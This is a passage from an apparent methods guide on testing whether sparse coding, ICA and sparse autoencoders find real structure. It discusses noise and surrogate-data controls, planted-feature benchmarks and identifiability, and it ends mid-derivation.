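An auditor can train the method, with the same preprocessing and settings, on input that lacks the structure in question. This control works even when nobody can derive the method's optima. If oriented filters also appear after training on noise, their orientation is not evidence of edges in the photographs. If they don't appear, the filters depend on something in the photographs, although this comparison alone doesn't identify what.

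### Oriented cells from random activity

In *From basic network principles to neural architecture* (1986), published ten years before Olshausen and Field's filters, Ralph Linsker simulated a network that developed oriented cells without any images as input. The cells were similar to the simple cells of visual cortex, although he had specified no preferred orientation and none of his rules was specific to vision.

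The network has several layers. Cells in the first layer are active at random and independently of each other. Each cell in a later layer receives connections from a neighbourhood of cells in the previous layer. A Hebb-type learning rule strengthens a connection if the cells it connects tend to be active together.

Although the activity starts out random, the wiring introduces correlations, so the oriented layer never receives unstructured input. Neighbouring cells in the second layer draw input from overlapping neighbourhoods and therefore tend to be active together. Later layers contain centre-surround cells, which are excited by activity in the middle of a small disc and inhibited by activity around the middle, or the reverse. In his review *Perceptual Neural Organization* (1990), Linsker traces the correlations that produce oriented cells to this centre-surround processing.

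MacKay and Miller, in *Analysis of Linsker's Simulations of Hebbian rules*, worked out how correlations can turn into orientation. They studied the connections from the second layer to the third, where Linsker had found some cells with two lobes, one of positive and one of negative connections. On average over the random activity, the strength wᵢ of connection i changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = k₁ + Σⱼ (Qᵢⱼ + k₂) wⱼ

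until it reaches a fixed upper or lower limit. Here Qᵢⱼ is the covariance of inputs i and j, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that the modeller chooses. Before the limits take effect, the equation is linear. Each eigenvector of the matrix with entries Qᵢⱼ + k₂ is then a pattern of connections that grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, and the fastest-growing pattern tends to win. The network has no preferred direction, so these patterns combine a profile from centre to edge with a wave around the circle, much like the waves on the ring of pixels. Three of them matter most:

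| Pattern of connections | Growth rate with k₂ = 0 | Growth rate with k₂ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| One sign throughout | 2.26 | −17.8 |
| Two lobes of opposite sign | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centre-surround | 0.41 | 0.66 |

When k₂ is zero, the one-sign pattern grows fastest and the cell has no orientation. Linsker set k₂ to −3. In the equation, k₂ multiplies the sum of all the connection strengths, which is zero for the two-lobed pattern, so changing k₂ doesn't affect that pattern. But a negative k₂ suppresses the one-sign pattern, and the two-lobed pattern then grows fastest. While it grows a thousandfold, the centre-surround pattern grows only about 95-fold. The angle of the boundary between the lobes depends on the random initial strengths. Raising k₁ gives the centre-surround pattern a head start, and over a middle range of k₁ values that pattern dominates instead.

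Orientation in this layer therefore requires negative connections, a constraint on the balance of positive and negative connections, and correlations that fall off with distance. MacKay and Miller note that the first two may be biologically problematic. They also found that making connections denser near the middle of each neighbourhood, as Linsker did, mattered less than he had suspected, because an even density gives qualitatively the same patterns.

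The requirements differ in the later layer that receives input from centre-surround cells, where, according to Linsker, oriented cells develop even if all incoming connections are positive. Whether that layer develops oriented or centre-surround cells depends on the radius of the neighbourhood and on how strong a correlation must be to strengthen a connection.

Linsker's result was useful to biologists because macaques have orientation-selective cells at birth, before they have seen anything. For an auditor, the result means oriented units can come from wiring and a learning rule, so their orientation alone is weak evidence about the input.

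### Sparse coding on noise

The 1996 filters came from sparse coding, a different method from Linsker's, so his result doesn't show that they were artifacts. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three sparse models on noise while designing an experiment for young animals. They drew each pixel independently from a heavy-tailed distribution, so most pixels were close to grey and a few were extreme. The models learned receptive fields concentrated on a few pixels, not bars or edges. When they mixed the noise with natural scenes, very little orientation selectivity remained once noise made up more than half of the input. One model still showed traces of the single-pixel pattern with 90% natural scenes.

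The sparseness objective therefore doesn't produce oriented fields from every input. It did produce localised fields from this noise, but white noise can have structure that a sparse method detects, even though its pixels are uncorrelated. If every pixel is an independent sparse source, the pixels themselves are the best sparse description, and the models recovered that description.

White Gaussian noise is a stricter baseline. Its distribution stays the same under any rotation, so no set of filters does better than a rotated copy of itself, and the filters learned depend on chance and the starting point. In two of the three models, adding Gaussian noise to natural scenes reduced orientation selectivity more gradually than adding sparse noise did. An auditor therefore has to choose the noise with the objective in mind, and should be wary of sparse noise when auditing a sparse method.

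### Sparse outputs without edges

Roland Baddeley argued in 1996 that sparse filter outputs need not indicate interesting structure in an image. His argument concerns kurtosis, a common measure of sparseness, which is

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²

where x is the output, μ is its mean and E denotes an average. The fourth power gives extreme values a large weight. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its variance. (The values of 7.0 and 20 for Olshausen and Field's coefficients are on a scale that subtracts this 3.)

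Now suppose that a filter's output is Gaussian everywhere in a picture, but with a variance of 1 in half of the places and 9 in the other half. The average variance is 5, and its square is 25. A Gaussian with variance v and mean zero has an average fourth power of 3v², so the average over both halves is 3 × (1 + 81)/2 = 3 × 41. The kurtosis is

3 × 41/25 = 4.92

with no edge anywhere in the picture. In general, such a mixture has a kurtosis of 3(1 + Var(v)/v̄²), where v̄ is the average variance, so any variation in the variance raises it above 3.

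Photographs vary in this way, because a patch of sky has little contrast and a patch of foliage has a lot. A filter whose weights sum to zero does not respond to uniform brightness, and the spread of its output grows with the local contrast. Baddeley found that this variation alone predicts the kurtosis of such filters well. He also worked out which filters would have the highest kurtosis, and they did not resemble cells' receptive fields. The centre-surround ones would have the smallest possible scale, with a centre nearly as wide as the surround, and the oriented ones would always be vertical. Of all the filters he tested, one that subtracted a pixel from its neighbour had the highest kurtosis and the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. He concluded that explaining receptive fields requires other constraints.

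Sparse coding has such constraints, which is the main reply to Baddeley. Olshausen and Field's algorithm requires a set of basis functions that can together rebuild every patch, rather than the single sparsest filter. A set of vertical two-pixel differences couldn't do that. The learned set covered all positions, orientations and scales, and rebuilt the patches with an error of 10% of the image variance. It was also sparser than random basis functions on the same photographs, where the variation in contrast was the same. However, a small filter is exposed to more variation in contrast than one spread over the whole patch, so part of the gain in sparseness may still come from contrast.

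Eichhorn and colleagues also tested how much contrast explains. They fitted a model with only two parameters, in which the probability of a patch, after decorrelation, depends on its overall magnitude and not on its direction. This model does not depend on the shape of the filters, yet it fitted the filter responses significantly better than the model behind ICA, in which the responses are independent.

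Data drawn from such a model would make a useful surrogate. After whitening, every filter's output would have the same kurtosis, which could be high. The outputs could therefore be sparse, but ICA would not favour edges over any other pattern. ICA reliably learns localised, oriented filters from photographs, so photographs must contain structure that this surrogate lacks. Variation in contrast can thus explain much of the sparseness, but not the shape of the filters.

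### A noise test for a second stage

Noise controls are especially useful when a method works on the output of an earlier processing stage, because that stage adds its own structure. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, wanted to predict what cells in V2, the next visual area after V1, might respond to. They passed patches of wildlife photographs through 432 model complex cells, which covered 36 positions, four orientations and three frequency bands. Each cell adds the squared outputs of two oriented filters. They then ran ICA on the cells' outputs and found features that combined cells with similar positions and orientations across different frequency bands. They proposed that these features represent sharp edges, which contain many frequencies.

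But the model cells were oriented by design, and their filters overlapped. Even random input could therefore produce correlated outputs and orderly-looking features. To measure this, Hyvärinen and colleagues ran exactly the same analysis on patches of white Gaussian noise:

| Property of the learned features | Natural images | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling over frequencies above the noise's 99% quantile | 59% | 1%, by definition |
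| Same preferred place and orientation in every frequency band | 86% | 34% |

With noise as input, essentially no features pooled over frequencies, so the filters and ICA do not explain the pooling found with natural images. The orientation result is less clear-cut. If the strongest cell in each band were chosen at random from the 144 combinations of place and orientation, all three bands would agree in about one feature in 20,000. With noise as input, 34% of the features met the criterion, probably because the filters overlap. Someone who compared the 86% for natural images with the calculated chance level of almost zero would therefore have attributed to the images much structure that came from the filter bank.

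The white-noise control does not rule out other explanations. Unlike white noise, photographs have more variance at low frequencies than at high ones, and their contrast varies from place to place. A high-contrast area can excite cells in all frequency bands at once, so contrast alone might produce some pooling. Hyvärinen and colleagues gave every patch the same overall variance, which removes differences in contrast between patches but not within them. To separate the effect of edges from that of contrast, one would need surrogates that resemble photographs more closely.

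### A ladder of surrogate images

An auditor can build a series of surrogates, each of which keeps more of the original than the one before:

| Surrogate image | What it keeps | If the pattern survives, it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Mean and variance of the pixels | Any relation between pixels |
| Matched spectrum | Also the strength of each wave, and so all pairwise correlations | Edges, lines or variation in contrast beyond what chance produces |
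| Matched spectrum and local variance | Also where contrast is high or low | Edges and lines beyond what the contrast map contains |

She matches the spectrum by randomising the phases, as Olshausen and Field did for PCA. She can also match the local variance by measuring the contrast around each point of the photograph and scaling the noise to fit. This scaling disturbs the spectrum somewhat, so she has to correct the spectrum and repeat both steps. If she measures contrast over very small areas, the contrast map will trace the outlines of objects, and the surrogate will contain the edges it was supposed to lack.

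Comparing neighbouring rows narrows down the source of a pattern. A pattern that appears with a matched spectrum but not with white noise depends on pairwise correlations. One that appears only with photographs depends on something that all three surrogates lack, which could be edges, texture or the way objects hide each other.

Physiologists use similar surrogates as stimuli. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* describes synthetic textures with natural-looking structure and phase-randomised versions with the same spectrum. On average, V1 neurons fire equally to both, while V2 neurons fire more to the natural-looking ones. The average firing rate in V1 is therefore no evidence that its neurons detect structure beyond the spectrum, although individual neurons may.

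Other surrogates keep more complex statistics or isolate a single one. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes how to make the natural-looking textures by adjusting white noise until the outputs of a set of model V1 cells have the same joint statistics as for a photograph. These images are a demanding control for claims about objects but a poor one for claims about edges, because matching the outputs of edge detectors restores much of the edge structure.

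In *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images*, Perrinet (2016) varied the sparseness of synthetic textures while keeping their spectrum fixed. He placed copies of a small round template at random positions and changed the share of positions in use. The result is ordinary filtered noise when every position is in use, and resembles raindrops on water when only a few are. The sparse textures contain no oriented elements, so if a method returned oriented filters from them, the orientation could not have come from such elements.

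### Surrogate text

Researchers can make a similar ladder for text. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) proves that n-gram statistics, the frequencies of runs of n tokens, are equivalent to statistical moments. Single-token frequencies correspond to means, and pair frequencies to covariances.

| Surrogate text | How to make it | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled words | Draw every word independently, according to its frequency in the corpus | Order, topics and documents |
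| Shuffled words | Permute the words within a sentence or document | Grammar and order, but not the choice of words |
| n-gram-matched text | Draw each token according to how often it follows the previous n − 1 tokens | Most dependencies over longer distances |

Shuffling words within documents preserves context that resampling from the whole corpus removes. For the Arabic script latent, shuffling within documents leaves Arabic words among other Arabic words, while resampling scatters them among English ones. If the latent still responds to the scattered words, the tokens are enough to activate it without Arabic context.

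Shuffling the words of a text may also leave many of its statistics intact. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) points out that shuffling words preserves Zipf's law, the regular way in which word frequency falls with rank, whereas shuffling letters destroys the words themselves. In *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, randomly permuting all the words of a text hardly changed its estimated entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is.

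For some claims, the shuffle removes nothing relevant. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) represents each word by a fixed vector and studies whether related words come in bursts. Shuffling is a good control for that question because it changes only the order of the words. But it preserves the covariance matrix of the vectors exactly, and therefore every principal component. If someone used the same shuffle to test a pattern in the components, every surrogate would give the same value as the real text, and the p-value would be 1 however meaningful the pattern was. The vectors inside a language model do change when the words are shuffled, because they depend on the surrounding words.

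A 2026 study applied word shuffling to language models. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) identifies neurons and SAE latents associated with particular languages in two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers shuffled the words within each sentence of the evaluation text, identified the units again, and compared the two sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either set. (If each set has 100 units and 60 are in both, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43.)

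After the text was shuffled, the overlap with the original sets was moderate to high for neurons in all languages, but some sets of SAE latents were less stable. Rewriting the text in Latin letters changed the sets much more. If a unit responds to shuffled Hindi as it does to ordinary Hindi, its activity isn't evidence that the model represents Hindi grammar, even if the unit looks like a "Hindi" feature. The shuffle preserves script, vocabulary and the frequencies of particular tokens, so it can't show which of these the unit responds to.

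The experiment tested which units respond to a language, not what SAE training creates. Testing the training would require training a new SAE on activations from surrogate text and repeating every later step. A researcher could then compare the new SAE with the original on, for instance, the number of latents with high auto-interpretability scores. Few researchers, if any, seem to have done this with shuffled or n-gram-matched text. The nearest equivalent of white noise is a control by Heap and colleagues, who replaced the token embeddings with random vectors and obtained scores near chance.

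### Text outside the training distribution

This control is harder to interpret for language models than for image filters. Olshausen and Field's algorithm learns directly from images, so one can train it from scratch on noise. An SAE learns from the activations of a language model that has already been trained on ordinary text. Scrambling the text removes grammar, but it also produces input that was rare or absent in the model's training data, and the activations may change for that reason alone.

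A pattern that survives the scrambling doesn't depend on the structure that the scrambling destroyed, but a pattern that disappears is harder to interpret. It may have depended on that structure, or the model may have stopped working normally. A partial check is to measure something that the scrambling shouldn't affect, such as whether latents for individual words still respond to those words. If they don't, the disappearance of a grammatical latent isn't evidence that it represented grammar.

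Unfamiliar text can also make SAE training less reliable. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds share fewer features when the training data fall outside the model's pretraining distribution or capabilities. SAEs trained on text the model had generated shared more features across seeds than SAEs trained on instruction data, but fewer than SAEs trained on web text. An auditor who compares one SAE trained on real text with one trained on scrambled text could therefore mistake ordinary variation between seeds for an effect of grammar. She should train several SAEs on each kind of text and compare the differences between the two groups with the differences within them.

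A language model can adapt to a long surrogate text as it reads. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* found that, during training, language models get better, then worse, then better again at predicting text sampled from low-order statistics. The paper attributes this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up regularities from the text in front of it. Activations near the end of a long n-gram passage may therefore differ from those at the start, so the auditor should use the same passage lengths and token positions for real and surrogate text.

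Training a new language model on the altered text from the beginning avoids the problem of unfamiliar text. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) does this to study how easily models learn different languages. One set of alterations applies the same fixed permutation to all strings of the same length. The change is reversible, so no information is lost, but tokens that were neighbours may end up far apart. An auditor could train SAEs on these models and on models of ordinary text, then compare them to see which kinds of latents depend on the original word order.

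Training a new network on permuted text is expensive for large models, and it changes the system being studied. The new network may solve the prediction task differently, so the comparison tests what training on such text can produce, not how the original network uses word order.

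## Plant a known structure and see whether the method finds it

Training on noise shows whether a method returns structure that the data lack. A positive control tests whether the method misses structure that is there or returns something else in its place. The auditor builds artificial data from parts she has chosen, runs the method on the data alone, and counts how many parts it recovers. She can't do this count for a brain or a language model, because nobody knows their true parts.

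### Three sets of artificial images

Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm this way on three sets of images. In the first set, each image consisted of single pixels with independent random strengths, drawn from a distribution sharply peaked at zero. The second set used gratings (stripes that fill the whole image) in place of pixels. The third used Gabor patches, stripes that fade with distance from a centre, which are a standard description of simple cells' receptive fields. These patches overlapped, so they were not orthogonal to one another. The basis functions started out random each time.

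The algorithm returned pixels from the first set, gratings from the second and Gabor patches from the third. Like the experiments with noise, this shows that the sparseness objective doesn't produce Gabor-like output from every input.

PCA would fail this test. If the elements of a complete perpendicular set have independent strengths with the same variance v, the covariance matrix is v times the identity, whether the elements are pixels or gratings. Every direction then has the same variance, so PCA can't distinguish the two sets.

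However, all three sets consisted of independent, sparse elements, as the algorithm assumes. The tests show that the algorithm can find such elements when they exist, but not whether photographs are made of them. Olshausen and Field presented the results as pictures and did not report how many elements the algorithm missed.

### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such a count for SAEs. They built artificial activation vectors as

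x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ, with i running from 1 to 3,200

Here fᵢ is a fixed unit vector in a random direction in 100 dimensions, bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the feature's strength, typically about 1. On average, 20 features were active per input. All features were equally frequent in one version, while in the other their frequencies had a long tail, as they do in practice, ranging from about 6% of inputs down to about three in a million. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

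The recovery of a feature is its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

A cosine above 0.8 (an angle of less than about 37 degrees) counts as a success. Chance would almost never produce a success, since the nearest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.35. But the threshold is lenient in other ways. If two features have a cosine of 0.35 with each other, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.82 with both and counts as recovering both.

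| SAE design | How it limits activity | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Same number of latents for every input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Fixed average number over a batch of inputs | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but nested parts of the dictionary must each rebuild the input | 0.03% | 7–9% |

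The Matryoshka figure for equal frequencies comes from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The three designs that failed with equal frequencies still explained about 67% of the variance. When the frequencies had a long tail, all four designs explained about 71%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The success is somewhat surprising, because the true number of active features varied from input to input, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to that variation.

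### Good reconstruction without the right parts

The long tail of feature frequencies explains much of the gap between reconstruction and recovery, because squared error weights each feature in proportion to how often it is active. In this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half of the features with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

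This can't be the reason when all features are equally frequent. But 3,200 directions, even wrong ones, cover a 100-dimensional space fairly well. The nearest of 3,200 random directions captures about 12% of a random vector's squared length (0.35²). If each of 20 steps removed 12% of what was left, only about 8% would remain. This estimate is rough, and an SAE selects its latents in a single pass instead of step by step, but it shows how a dictionary with few or no true features can rebuild most of the data.

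### When recovery is possible in principle

A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary could explain the same data equally sparsely, except one that only reorders or rescales its elements. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that two conditions guarantee identifiability when at most k elements are active at a time.

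One condition, the spark condition, requires that no vector can be built in two different ways from k or fewer parts. For example, the parts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) violate it for k = 2, because the vector (1, 1) could be the third part alone or the sum of the other two. The condition holds if every set of 2k parts is linearly independent, so the space needs at least 2k dimensions. Random directions meet the condition once the space has that many dimensions. The 100 dimensions in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment therefore allow up to 50 active features, and more than 50 would almost never be active at once.

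The data must also contain enough examples of the different combinations of parts. One of Hillar and Sommer's guarantees requires k + 1 random samples for every possible combination of k parts. For combinations of 20 features out of 3,200, that is about 10⁵³ samples. That many samples are sufficient but not necessary, and TopK evidently worked with far fewer.

The theorem applies only to a method that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k active parts. An SAE that explains 71% of the variance doesn't meet the first condition. Plascencia's SAEs nearly met it, but those with 256 latents had 75 to 123 active at a time, counting even tiny activations. Since 64 independent directions can reconstruct any vector in a 64-dimensional space if their coefficients can be positive or negative, near-perfect reconstruction with that many latents is hardly evidence that the directions are right.

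Hillar and Sommer also describe a case in which the method worked although the learned dictionary looked meaningless. Researchers compressed patches of photographs to half their size by mixing the pixels at random, then ran sparse coding on the compressed data. The learned elements looked like noise. But when they correlated each element's activity with the original pixels, they found the familiar Gabor patches, which showed that the sparse activities had survived the compression.

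*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines whether a trained network's activations could meet such conditions, using idealised networks trained to classify inputs. At the optimum, if the activations have enough dimensions, the part that affects the classification is a linear function of the underlying variables. Sparse dictionary learning can then recover those variables, provided they are sparse and satisfy the spark condition. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and the guarantee no longer applies.

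The true features of real networks are unknown, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a weaker criterion than recovering them. It calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs return nearly the same dictionary and activities. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, but if runs disagree, at least one must be wrong. The paper also proves that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activities, because with some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents.

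Their positive result assumes, among other things, that for any latent there is some chance that two random inputs share that latent and no other. Strictly nested concepts violate this assumption. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of hierarchy that leads to absorption.

### The wrong number of active latents

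An SAE can learn the wrong dictionary if the researcher sets the wrong sparsity, even when the correct dictionary is identifiable in principle. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature, B, tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with a target of two active latents recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution with a target of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of B. When B instead tended to occur without the others, those latents took on a negative component of B.

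A short calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that B has strength 1 and is active on a share p of all inputs, but on a share q of the inputs where feature A is active. If the limit on active latents leaves no room for B's own latent on those inputs, and the constant vector b already supplies the average amount p, then mixing an amount t of B into A's latent gives an average squared error along B of

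q(1 − q) + (q − p − t)²

The error is smallest when t = q − p, which is positive if the features tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, mixing in 0.2 of B lowers the error from 0.28 to 0.24.

In a larger test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 50 features, with an average of 11 active at a time. With a target of 5 active latents, every latent in the SAE was a mixture of features. This SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same number of active latents. Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, and here they would reject the correct dictionary. With a target of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were correct.

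For a language model, nobody knows the right number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number at which the decoder directions overlap least on average. In the artificial data, this gave the true value of 11. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, it coincided with the best performance on probing tasks. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

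A wrong sparsity target can't explain the poor recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found, because their target was correct on average and their features were independent.

### How crowded should the planted data be?

Korznikov and colleagues planted 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least 32 latents per dimension. But the same ratio produces much more overlap in a small space than in a large one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the fact that the squared cosine between two random directions in D dimensions follows a Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2) distribution. This makes it possible to calculate the typical overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour, ignoring signs:

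| Planted data | Features | Dimensions | Overlap with nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 0.36 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 |
| 32 features per dimension at Gemma-2-2B's width | 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.09 |

An overlap of 0.36 between random directions in 2,304 dimensions would require more than 10⁶⁰ features. So if a language model's features point in roughly random directions, they are likely to be far less crowded than the features in the small experiment.

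Crowding makes the encoder's task harder. Suppose an encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction. An active feature gives a reading of about 1, but in 100 dimensions the other 20 active features add random interference of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45. Dozens of the roughly 3,180 inactive features will then give a higher reading than a typical active one. With 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions and 160 active at a time, the interference is about 0.26, and only about five inactive features will read higher than a typical active one.

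Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only make the task harder, since their features lacked the correlations found in real networks. Correlations would make it harder, but a realistic number of dimensions would make it easier. However, TopK recovered nearly every feature when the data were just as crowded but all features were equally frequent, so crowding alone did not make recovery impossible. The experiment is good evidence that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, but weak evidence about what share of a language model's features an SAE recovers.

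TopK's advantage on the simplified data is also weak evidence that it is the best design. On real activations, TopK SAEs with randomly fixed components did nearly as well as fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues consider the advantage an artifact of the simplified data.

### Correlated and nested features

SynthSAEBench adds several properties that the independent features lacked. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A child in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Feature frequencies fall with rank, as word frequencies do, and some features are correlated. About 34 of all the features are active at a time. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE this small cannot give every feature its own latent, and squared error then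 encourages latents that mix features, so part of its shortfall in recovering the features comes from its size.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used F1 to score how well each latent's activity matched that of its closest feature. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. Supervised linear probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

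SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder, which picks latents one at a time to fit what remains unexplained, reconstructed the data best but recovered the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A more thorough search can evidently use the overlap between directions to improve reconstruction without finding the features.

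When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last, with average recoveries of 0.64 and 0.31 at 20 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of the designs they tested. They did not test plain TopK, but Matryoshka beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU in their study and did not beat either in the other. The two teams trained and scored their SAEs differently. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the nearest latent to each true feature, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the latents or paired latents and features one to one. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule and the training details.

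The ranking can also change with the geometry of the planted features. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) planted 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and gave them all an adjustable share of one common direction. Without the common part, every design they tested worked reasonably well. When it dominated (a setting of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), more than 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs were never active. Chaudhry et al. trained all the SAEs without the usual methods for reviving unused latents, so this result may overstate the problem in practice.

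A method that succeeds on planted data can be expected to succeed on real data only where the real data resemble the planted data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to plant. They argue that failure is more informative, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This argument works only if the planted data are no harder than real data in other respects, such as crowding. An auditor can vary one planted property at a time until the method no longer recovers the planted structure, and then consider whether the real activations might lie beyond that point.

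Researchers can also use planted data to test the scores by which they judge SAEs on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks whether several common scores, including probing accuracy, rise and fall with the quality of SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench.

### Networks trained on board games

Board games offer a compromise between artificial vectors and language models. A network trained on transcripts of chess games develops its own activations, but the position of every piece is known. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct the board from SAE latents. The best SAEs scored 0.85, against 0.98 for linear probes, so they missed some information present in the activations. Without the probes, we couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed this information or the network had never represented it.

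A method can score well against a known answer if that answer is easy to guess. The SAEs scored 0.52 at the network's first layer, even though probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, and the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded those squares.

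## Change the objective, the starting point and the settings

When real data has no planted parts to count, an auditor can still check which results stay the same after changing the objective, the random starting values, or settings such as the dictionary size. If a sparseness penalty created a pattern, there is no particular reason to expect the same pattern from a method without that penalty. A pattern that still appears without the penalty is therefore less likely to be a product of it.

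When a second method returns the same pattern, the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of the first, but how much less likely depends on the second method. Suppose the second method would return a real pattern 90% of the time. If it would return an artifact of the first method only 10% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds that the pattern is real by 0.9/0.1 = 9. But if both methods have the same bias, the second might return the artifact 80% of the time, and agreement would multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Agreement from more methods with that bias would add little further evidence.

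### Five algorithms and three senses

In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011) made such a comparison on a large scale. They trained five algorithms on photographs, sounds and records of touch, and compared the results with published data from the visual, auditory and somatosensory cortex. To collect the touch data, they had volunteers in blue gloves grasp objects dusted with white powder, which marked the points of contact.

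The algorithms were ICA, sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder, K-means (which sorts inputs into clusters) and a restricted Boltzmann machine (a network that learns the probabilities of its inputs). Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and reported the best settings for each algorithm. None of the five was decisively better. With so many models, some could have fitted the recordings by luck, so the researchers also chose each algorithm's settings using one sense and tested them on the other two. The fit was slightly worse, but the algorithms still matched the same properties of the cells.

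Saxe and colleagues also changed the input images to imitate goggles that kittens had worn in an earlier experiment. They removed all but one orientation from photographs and mixed the results with ordinary pictures. All five algorithms then learned an excess of filters at that orientation. The distribution of filter orientations therefore depends on the images under each of these objectives.

Still, the agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than it appears. Saxe and colleagues chose algorithms that learn sparse representations and were already known to give filters like those of simple cells, so the comparison excluded algorithms that learn something else from photographs. All five also received whitened input. They failed in the same ways, too. For example, none produced the round, single-blob fields of some simple cells. These shared failures suggest a shared cause, which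 could be the preprocessing or the preference for sparseness. Exchanging one of the five algorithms for another would not reveal that cause.

PCA is a more informative comparison because its objective does not reward sparseness. On the touch data, its components typically spanned several fingers, while the five algorithms learned fields confined to a single finger, as in the cortex. The single-finger fields therefore depend on something that the five algorithms share and PCA lacks.

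### One learning rule behind many models

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why such different models agree. In their account, a neuron receives an input vector x through connections of strengths w, and fires at a rate y = g(wᵀx), where wᵀx is the weighted sum of its inputs. Each connection then changes in proportion to its own input and to some function h of the firing rate. Putting the two steps together gives

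Δw ∝ x h(g(wᵀx)) = x f(wᵀx)

where f combines g and h. Two models with the same f learn the same thing, however they divide the work between the neuron's response and its learning rule.

The rule also maximises something. Let F be the function whose slope is f. By the chain rule, the gradient of F(wᵀx) with respect to w is x f(wᵀx). On average, each step therefore moves w uphill on

⟨F(wᵀx)⟩

where the angle brackets denote the average over all inputs. The length of w has to stay fixed, because otherwise the neuron could often raise this average just by strengthening all its connections.

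Sparse coding with a single unit turns out to be a case of this rule. Its cost is ½‖x − wy‖² + λS(y). If w has length one, the best activity for a given input satisfies

y + λS′(y) = wᵀx

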